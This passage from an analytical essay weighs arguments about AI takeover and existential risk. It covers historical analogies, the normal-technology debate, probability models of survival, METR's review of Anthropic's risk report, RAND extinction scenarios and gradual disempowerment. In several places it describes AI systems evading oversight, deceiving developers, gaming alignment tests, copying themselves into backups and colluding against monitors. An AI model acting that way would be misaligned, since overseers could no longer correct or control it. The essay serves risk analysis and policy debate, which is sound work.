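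Power depends on more than intelligence, however. People with brains much like ours have lived for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were few and had simple tools. Their power grew when they farmed, wrote things down and cooperated in large numbers. A modern engineer alone in a rainforest has no great advantage over a chimpanzee, and a very intelligent AI system without money, tools or allies might be similarly weak.

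Defenders of the comparison reply that chimpanzees lack the intelligence to develop farming and writing, no matter how much time they had. AI would not need 300,000 years, since its training already includes much of what people have written. Developers can also run huge numbers of copies of a model. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that millions of AI systems controlling weapons and large parts of the economy could threaten humanity even if each were only about as intelligent as a person.

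Another objection is that AI models need not want to dominate anyone, because developers reward them for useful work, whereas evolution favoured humans who competed for food, mates and rank. But AI might overpower people without wanting to dominate them, just as people cleared the apes' forests for timber and farmland without any hostility towards apes. Almost any long-term aim is also easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Cappelen and colleagues add that developers will deliberately train some competitive aims into AI workers, because companies want workers that help them beat their rivals.

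These replies assume a system with lasting aims of its own. A model that answers one question and stops has no use for extra resources such as a power station. Nielsen expects commercial pressure to produce more independent systems, because personal assistants, trading programs and military robots all work better when they can act by themselves. Systems are already becoming more independent, but a system can carry out an assigned task independently without having a separate aim. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, observes that today's models usually misbehave in ways related to the task. For example, they take forbidden shortcuts to finish it, but they generally don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing something unrelated. The essay accepts that this could change as models improve.

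People also have some control over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans. Developers design AI systems, choose what they learn and test them before release, though they do all of this imperfectly. The comparison with apes therefore supports the claim that a far more capable agent could take control of our future, but it provides little evidence about whether developers will build one whose aims conflict with ours.

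### Conquests by small forces

The conquests of the early sixteenth century suggest that one group can overpower another with a much smaller advantage than humans have over chimpanzees. Those conquests took only a few years and set equally intelligent people against each other, whereas humans and chimpanzees diverged over millions of years.

- In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.
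- In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby.
- In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with roughly 1,200 men.

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used all three as precedents for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. He inferred that a group with a tiny share of the world's resources but somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes overcome a far larger society. An AI system might also start with very few resources.

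Historians would object that the Spaniards had help from disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor and a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father a few years before Pizarro marched inland, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. AI has no ready equivalent, although it might be able to make one. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* recounts a fictional scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an escaped AI releases a virus so that people, desperate for a cure, will give it computing power. The story is not evidence that an AI could do this. Malacca is a better reply to the objection, because the Portuguese had no such advantage over people in Asia, who had long lived with the same diseases. However, Albuquerque captured only a port there.

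Local allies matter even more. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, so one could describe the conquest as a rebellion with Spanish help. People who worry about AI accept this and draw the further warning that a newcomer doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can exploit their quarrels. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reasons to use the Spaniards against their old enemy, but Spain ended up ruling them too. Governments and companies that rely on AI to beat one another could make a similar mistake.

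The conquerors also had a secure base, since ships brought Cortés reinforcements from places the Aztecs could not reach. AI systems, by contrast, run on chips and electricity that people supply, and people have ways to switch them off or restore earlier versions. Nielsen doubts that a shutdown would be simple, and asks whether society could turn off Facebook if it proved harmful, now that so many people and powerful interests depend on it. This is a fair objection for AI systems that much of the economy relies on, but a weaker one for a new model that only its developer uses.

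We also can't infer how often small forces win from three famous victories. About 300 Spaniards marched into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. The conquests show that a takeover from a weak starting position is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how likely one is, particularly when the intended victims built the attacker and can study it.

Nielsen thinks the whole debate pays too much attention to whether machines escape control. He worries more about the destructive power that advanced AI would give whoever uses it. For instance, an AI that deeply understands biology could help a cult design a lethal virus, even if it had no aims of its own. He argues that making AI more obedient would not remove this danger and might hasten it, because obedient systems sell better. His argument usefully corrects the focus on conquest, but it concerns misuse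 as much as misalignment.

### Electricity as the opposing precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also make power the central question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they draw a more reassuring conclusion. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't mean that AI will be unimportant. They reject the habit, common to utopian and dystopian forecasts, of treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

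**Capability and power.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale. They think power matters instead, and define it as the ability to change one's surroundings. Technology has greatly increased human power without any comparable change in the human brain, and AI could do the same if people stay in charge of it. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

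They also expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. It does so at chess, but chance limits how well anyone can predict an election. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

**Slow diffusion.** Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products. Large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and the greatest effects come later, when people reorganise their work around it. Electricity followed this pattern. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but many factories at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. Productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged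 their factories.

Safety concerns slow AI's adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

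**Resilience.** Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. In their phishing example, an AI model can't reliably tell whether an email it is asked to write is fraudulent, so the best defences are spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. They also want auditors and monitors to watch AI systems, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

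Resilience is a good policy against bounded harm whichever side is right. But it depends on being able to recover, so it can't help after an extinction and may not help after a permanent loss of control. The electricity comparison also leaves out planning, the feature of AI that worried people in the first place. We can learn a good deal from it about how quickly offices will reorganise, but much less about a system that looks for gaps in its monitoring.

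### The AI Futures Project's reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, so hospitals' caution is a poor measure of it. Many doctors didn't wait for their hospital to approve a tool. In one study the paper cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

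Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answered such figures by pointing out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours can be a poor measure of influence, because a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. This is true, although the official can still ignore the chatbot's advice.

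The disagreement over AI companies is more important. The AI Futures Project argues that these companies can use AI to build better AI long before ordinary businesses have adapted, because they face little regulation, know the tools well and don't have to redesign factories. It expects this feedback to produce systems so capable that present limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most benefits and risks come from deploying AI, so faster research need not mean faster effects on the world. This may hold for jobs and medicine, but the argument is weaker for misalignment, because a dangerous model could cause harm from inside the company that trained it.

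The two sides also disagree about how much real-world practice a machine needs. Learning to drive took AI decades, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why future systems should need more experience than a person does. It also denies that the best human performance is a natural limit. Human forecasting, for example, has improved since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it in the mid-1980s. Researchers later identified unusually good forecasters and found better ways to combine predictions, so anyone estimating the limit before then would have put it lower.

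The AI Futures Project compares controlling AI to security against criminals and spies. Good passwords and spam filters stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency with enough time and money will probably get past them. Spy agencies therefore also take care that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. By the same reasoning, monitoring might contain modest AI systems for a while, but a superintelligent one would also need aims compatible with ours. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which warns of the danger from superintelligence, describes the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as already equal to a nation state's by March 2026.

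### What happened in 2026

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the AI Futures Project on research inside AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is rough because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models and people still supervised the work. The figure has become part of a public argument over the company's conduct, which Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace also supports the AI Futures Project, but METR says that much of the evidence it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

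A widely used technology can still take years to reorganise an economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and the research figures don't contradict this. A June progress report from METR (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. Such work suits AI because a computer can quickly check whether the copy behaves like the original. Nobody can check a hospital's new procedures or a government's economic policy so quickly. So Narayanan's distinction between what a model can do in a test and what a product achieves in use still matters.

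Recent results cast more doubt on their prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than people. In spring 2025, professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question in comparisons run by the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals' lead was only 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but it would be a striking coincidence if AI scores stopped improving just at the human level, unless chance really does limit accuracy to that level.

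Narayanan and Kapoor have warned readers not to judge their view by the latest model. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that anyone converted by that disappointment had possibly misunderstood the essay. They would presumably say the same to anyone who turned against their view because of an impressive model. In September 2026, they addressed that year's break-ins in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay of over 13,000 words that they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

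### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to find where the two sides disagree. Instead of asking how AI might destroy humanity, they ask how humanity might survive for the next few thousand years, and they identify four main "survival stories":

1. **Technical plateau.** The science proves too difficult, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
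2. **Cultural plateau.** People could build such AI but agree on a lasting ban.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its aims give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. **Oversight.** Some powerful systems do have that aim, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity needs only one of these to succeed. Let a, b, c and d be the chances that each succeeds, in order, given that the earlier ones have failed. Destruction then requires all four to fail:

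P(destruction) = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

If a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Someone more confident in alignment than in the other three might choose 10% for a plateau, 20% for a ban, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight. The chance that all four fail is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22%.

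The formula is very sensitive to such choices. The chance of destruction is 66% if each story has a 10% chance of success, but one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the second set of numbers unreasonably confident. They point out that someone who is 80% sure that powerful AI will never arrive must still give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance of success to keep the total risk down to 5%.

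Their method is useful because it makes optimists explain what they are relying on, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. Each probability also has to be conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, which is easy to forget. Suppose alignment and oversight each look 50% likely to work. If alignment failed because a model had learned to deceive its developers, oversight would probably be less likely to work too. Lowering oversight's chance to 20% in the first example raises the overall risk from 6% to 10%.

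The results also depend on the number of stories. Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not quite fit any of the four, because they think AI could become very capable without people ever giving it much power. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the first result to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for further stories, but they see no obvious reason why more would justify extreme optimism.

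Part of the dispute is about how long humanity has to stay safe. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years is about 63%. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 1.5%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will keep improving steadily, since each new ability may bring a period in which safeguards lag behind. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to look that far ahead. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

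Over the next decade or two, the main differences concern the first and fourth stories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful limits on what AI can do, and they trust auditing and monitoring to improve along with it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to pass those limits within years and regards control as a way to gain time for alignment. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* takes a position between them. It argues that developers can use one AI to monitor another without much fear of collusion, because models don't yet seem to share secret aims. This monitoring would fail if future models learned to cooperate against their users.

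### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) addresses part of this question for the company's own models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most milder forms. It concludes that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, points out that the company's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

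METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

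The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, it also found the risk of sabotage low, partly because that model's abilities were limited too.

This offers only limited comfort to people who fear a takeover. In terms of the survival stories, humanity was relying mostly on the limits of current AI, which developers are working to remove. If alignment, oversight and a ban each have a 50% chance of success, reducing confidence in a technical plateau from 90% to 10% raises the chance of destruction from about 1% to 11%. But the review doesn't show that more capable models will have hostile aims. METR found that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment,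 which is different from finding a dangerous form of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite the review as evidence against an immediate catastrophe, and as a reason to use the available time to make society more resilient. The review gives less support to their confidence in auditing and monitoring. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and that a model may have learned to do well on alignment tests without becoming safer. The normal-technology view would have better support if independent evaluators found that a model clearly capable of causing a catastrophe was safe because of its aims or the controls around it.

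## How bad loss of control would be: recoverable harm, permanent disempowerment or extinction

Suppose the limits on AI's abilities that reassured METR disappear, and a developer loses control of a misaligned system far more capable than today's. It is still unclear how much damage would follow. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when researchers give their probability of "doom", some mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters.

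Some losses of control end quickly. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped its escaped research model within a few hours. A loss of control is existential only if it kills everyone or if nobody can ever reverse it.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. They did not assess whether an AI would try to kill everyone.

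The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places to target them all, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. This fits the famine models of nuclear war, in which about a billion people survive the largest exchange.

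Engineered pathogens worried the RAND researchers more. Still, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. An attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach isolated communities that had shut themselves off. The researchers could neither show that engineered pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to passages from their report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

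In the climate scenario, people could survive ordinary warming by moving towards the poles. But industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable if there were enough of them. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" that could refute its hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

In each scenario the AI would need four things:

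1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer argues that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing, though he accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger because people greatly value AI's benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent warming gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would help protect people from these threats whether or not AI caused them.

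Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), reviews the wider literature and mostly agrees that people are hard to wipe out. One estimate he cites, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year. Even the diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the Indigenous population, did not wipe it out. He calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined. He also cites a warning that the long survival record may mislead, because early humans did not depend on fragile global supply chains.

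He and RAND differ on intent. In the AI scenario he links most directly to extinction, a highly capable system comes to see human oversight as an obstacle, evades it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether people survive. He adds that many leading researchers consider this scenario highly unlikely. Such a system could cause extinction without aiming to, so RAND's first requirement is convincing for an AI using the three weapons RAND studied, but less so for one that already runs the world's industry.

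RAND also looked only at known dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed may be the greatest direct risk. One commenter fairly asked for a concrete example in response to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. The Observatory's main objection, however, doesn't depend on an unknown weapon. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they only need to break resistance. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

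The percentage is misleading because German troops had already overrun much of the country before the bombing. The more important difference is that Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years, whereas if AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to free it.

### Would an AI in control keep people alive?

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would kill them all. Living things contain energy it could use, and if it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove people, who had just built one superintelligence and might build a competitor. Soares accepts that people still keep horses because they like them, but the number of horses fell steeply once cars could do the horses' work.

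Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that a powerful AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing. It would have to expand its industry a little more slowly to keep the planet habitable, which he guessed would mean a delay of about a month and the loss of between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. A trillionth of humanity's annual budget is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

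However, an AI wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an AI letting the Earth's share of sunlight through to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, giving a stranger $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would refuse, but he presumably spends $77 on plenty of things he cares about only slightly, so the example shows only that the AI would need some reason to want people alive.

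Christiano thinks it is hard to be confident that an AI would have no such reason, because minds form preferences in messy ways. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he fears it would then build its own improved version of humans and discard the originals.

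Christiano sees more danger in conflict between AI systems. Growing a few days faster matters little to an AI without rivals, but it could decide a war between two equals. Neither might be willing to slow down to spare the people in its way. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover because it had no safer way to secure its position. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

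Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, breaks down a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, he guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
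| Industrial expansion ruins the conditions people need | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the average share of people killed to about half.

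The first row depends heavily on whether the AI cares at all about keeping people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that it has at least a small motive to do so, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough to protect people from industrial expansion. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance of protection. One commenter found his reasoning sensible but put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance of protection falls to 12%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and it is hard to think of an experiment on today's models that would settle which estimate is closer.

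### Survival without power

Human survival after a loss of control could still be grim. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might house them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

Permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe even if the AI treated people well, because people could never again correct mistakes in how it ran their lives. If it later decided to ration medicine or limit births, they could not stop it by voting, striking or fighting. Human dictatorships have so far been vulnerable because dictators die, officials change sides and other countries intervene. An AI system need not age, could copy itself and might not depend on human officials.

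How bad loss of control seems depends partly on what one values. Soares says he is mainly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful. A commenter on his post objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed, so telling them that AI will almost certainly kill everyone would be misleading if the real worry is who controls the distant future. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a related criticism, that Nick Bostrom's vision of the future worth protecting draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, and that most people may not share that vision. These are good reasons to specify which outcome one means. But someone with no interest in other galaxies could still object to losing every future choice about life on Earth.

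### Gradual routes

Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the AI version of this view the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event either kills everyone or does damage humanity can't recover from. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. These disruptions are problems people usually treat as social or ethical, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and declining trust in institutions. Under this hypothesis, the collapse doesn't require superintelligence, and the event that triggers it could be modest.

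As an invented example, suppose a society starts with 20 units of spare capacity for coping with emergencies. AI disruptions use up three units a year and repairs restore two. A shock that uses up five units does no lasting harm in the first year, but after 16 years only four units remain, and the same shock makes the society collapse. If repairs restored three units a year, the disruptions could continue forever without weakening the society.

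A collapse can be temporary, like the 2008 collapse in credit markets. For an accumulative catastrophe to be existential, the collapse would have to destroy what people need to rebuild, such as skills, energy supplies and working institutions, or leave something in place that kept them from trying.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar idea in three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will be much worse in combination than separately, and the combined harm will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. For example, disinformation might destroy trust in health officials just before terrorists released a disease they had made with AI's help. Bales assumes that many governments and companies continue to share power, that change is slow enough for people to understand, and that no AI seeks unlimited resources. These assumptions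 rule out the takeovers that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and Bales asks whether things could still go terribly wrong without them.

Bales wants only to show that this is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies how a space mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out benefits such as better cyber defence, so we can't judge from his list of harms whether AI would weaken society overall. His third claim is the hardest to support, because the first two could be true of a terrible crisis that ends. He also assumes that many groups share power, which makes recovery easier because a country in better condition could help the others. A permanent dictatorship would require the crisis to end that division of power.

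In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people as a whole could lose their influence without a collapse, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They say that economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they could not work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this work, those in charge have less reason to consider what ordinary people want. Competition also pushes them to replace people, since a company or country that refuses may fall behind. These changes reinforce one another, for instance when companies that profit from AI use the money to influence the laws on AI.

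The harm from this route might be permanent because people would lose the means of reversing it. A general strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers, and a government with AI police doesn't have to worry about whether officers will obey. One of the paper's authors, in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), expects that complete disempowerment could lead to extinction, quickly or gradually. He thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

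But people would start with votes, courts and property, and could use them before they lost their bargaining power. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their governments rely less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, remained one and put much of the revenue into a public fund. That suggests institutions can survive a government's becoming less dependent on its citizens if they are strong beforehand. However, even an oil state needs human soldiers and police. For disempowerment to become permanent, AI would have to replace people in these roles too, and governments would have to allow it.

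### Could people recover?

Two people can agree on how likely a loss of control is and still disagree greatly about existential risk. Suppose both give a 20% chance that people will lose control of powerful AI systems this century. If one thinks people would regain control nine times out of ten and the other thinks one time in ten, they put the chance of a permanent loss at 2% and 18%. If a quarter of permanent losses led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, their chances of extinction would be 0.5% and 4.5%. Raising that quarter to 90% would mean many more deaths, but the chances of an existential catastrophe would still be 2% and 18%, because a permanent loss of control counts as one even if humanity survives.

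A catastrophe with a lower initial death toll can be worse in the long run. A pandemic that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people, roughly as many as in the middle of the eighteenth century. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to eight billion in about 230 years. An AI takeover that killed 0.01% of humanity would cause about 800,000 deaths, but its effects might be permanent.

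People who expect recovery point out that humans live almost everywhere, so survivors in remote places could start again after a war or a pandemic. A hostile AI might keep searching for them, though, and they would be in danger even if it didn't. RAND's report warns that the risk of extinction could remain high even with a viable surviving population, because those people would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Living in a remote place also offers little protection against disempowerment, since people in an Andean village can't switch off data centres on another continent.

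If many companies have models of similar strength, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, rival models could also help to contain one that went wrong. This works only if the rivals don't share its fault, and models trained in similar ways may well share it. The rivals might also gain more from making a deal with the rogue system than from fighting it. If they did fight, people could be caught in the kind of conflict that Christiano considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Rival systems are therefore most useful early on, while people can still direct them and the rogue system is weak.

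Physical limits seem to offer firmer protection. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, so an AI would have to keep many people alive to keep running. Robots could remove this protection. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI could hire people. Depending on electricians would give an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them make decisions.

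People could repair the damage by shutting systems down, restoring clean copies and rebuilding services with older software, as organisations do after cyberattacks. This should work for many AI failures, but somebody has to recognise the problem first. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control and no consistent approach among AI companies to raising the alarm.

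Repair is also harder when the cause of the damage is still active. Unlike a flood, a misaligned system might store copies of itself in backups or interfere with the tools staff use to look for it. Recovery would then depend on things the system could not reach, such as offline backups, printed instructions and power stations that people can run by hand. Governments and companies would have to prepare these in advance, because they might not be able to trust their computers afterwards.

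## Expert estimates that rank AI beside other threats

Greenblatt's guesses about who would survive an AI takeover apply only if one happens. A government deciding how to divide its money between AI safety, vaccines and nuclear arms control also needs to know how likely each disaster is. Several groups of experts have tried to compare AI with older threats, and their estimates depend heavily on which AI disaster they had in mind.

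### The Lancet Commission

On 11 October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* presented an assessment of 17 threats to human health this century. It measured losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission modelled a best and a worst plausible future up to 2100 and counted the difference as the loss that policy could still prevent.

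Fifteen of the threats each account for more than a billion DALYs. The commission's report, quoted in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), equates a billion DALYs with two Covid-19 pandemics. Obesity ranks first with 23.1 billion, or about 46 pandemics, followed by low education and income inequality. The figures overlap, so adding them up would count some lost years twice.

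The commission singled out the other two threats as having "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to create biological weapons. It left out asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions because they are so unlikely before 2100, and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because nobody has made any yet.

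Malicious use differs from misalignment because the AI may do exactly what its user asks. Someone could accept everything the commission wrote about AI and still think that a model would never pursue aims of its own. Headlines saying that AI could end humanity omit this distinction.

The commission's own figures also combine misuse with misalignment. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to skilled forecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Both figures come from a 2022 tournament whose organisers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, whether or not anyone intended it. Many of the participants' arguments concerned AI systems that resist shutdown or use up resources people need. The figures therefore don't show how much of the risk comes from malicious use.

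DALYs are also a poor unit for extinction, because counting the healthy years lost by people alive today gives no weight to the people who would never be born or to whether the loss is permanent. As a rough illustration, if extinction took an average of 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of about 1.3 billion, barely enough to join the commission's list. A 3% chance is 9.6 billion, less than half the figure for obesity, though the comparison is loose because the obesity figure is a gap between two scenarios.

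### RAND's six threats

In 2024 RAND assessed six global threats for the US Department of Homeland Security, in a separate project from its study of extinction. The six were asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

Asteroid risk is the easiest to estimate. Craters and telescope surveys suggest that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in the next 75 years is about 0.015%. Pandemics have a long historical record, but modern medicine and travel make it an imperfect guide. AI risk is harder to estimate because there have been no AI catastrophes to count and the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet. RAND treated AI mainly as something that could make the other dangers worse and weaken the institutions that deal with them, and it gave no comparable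 probability.

The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar view after 18 months of meetings on AI and global risk. Its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks rather than simply adding a new category.

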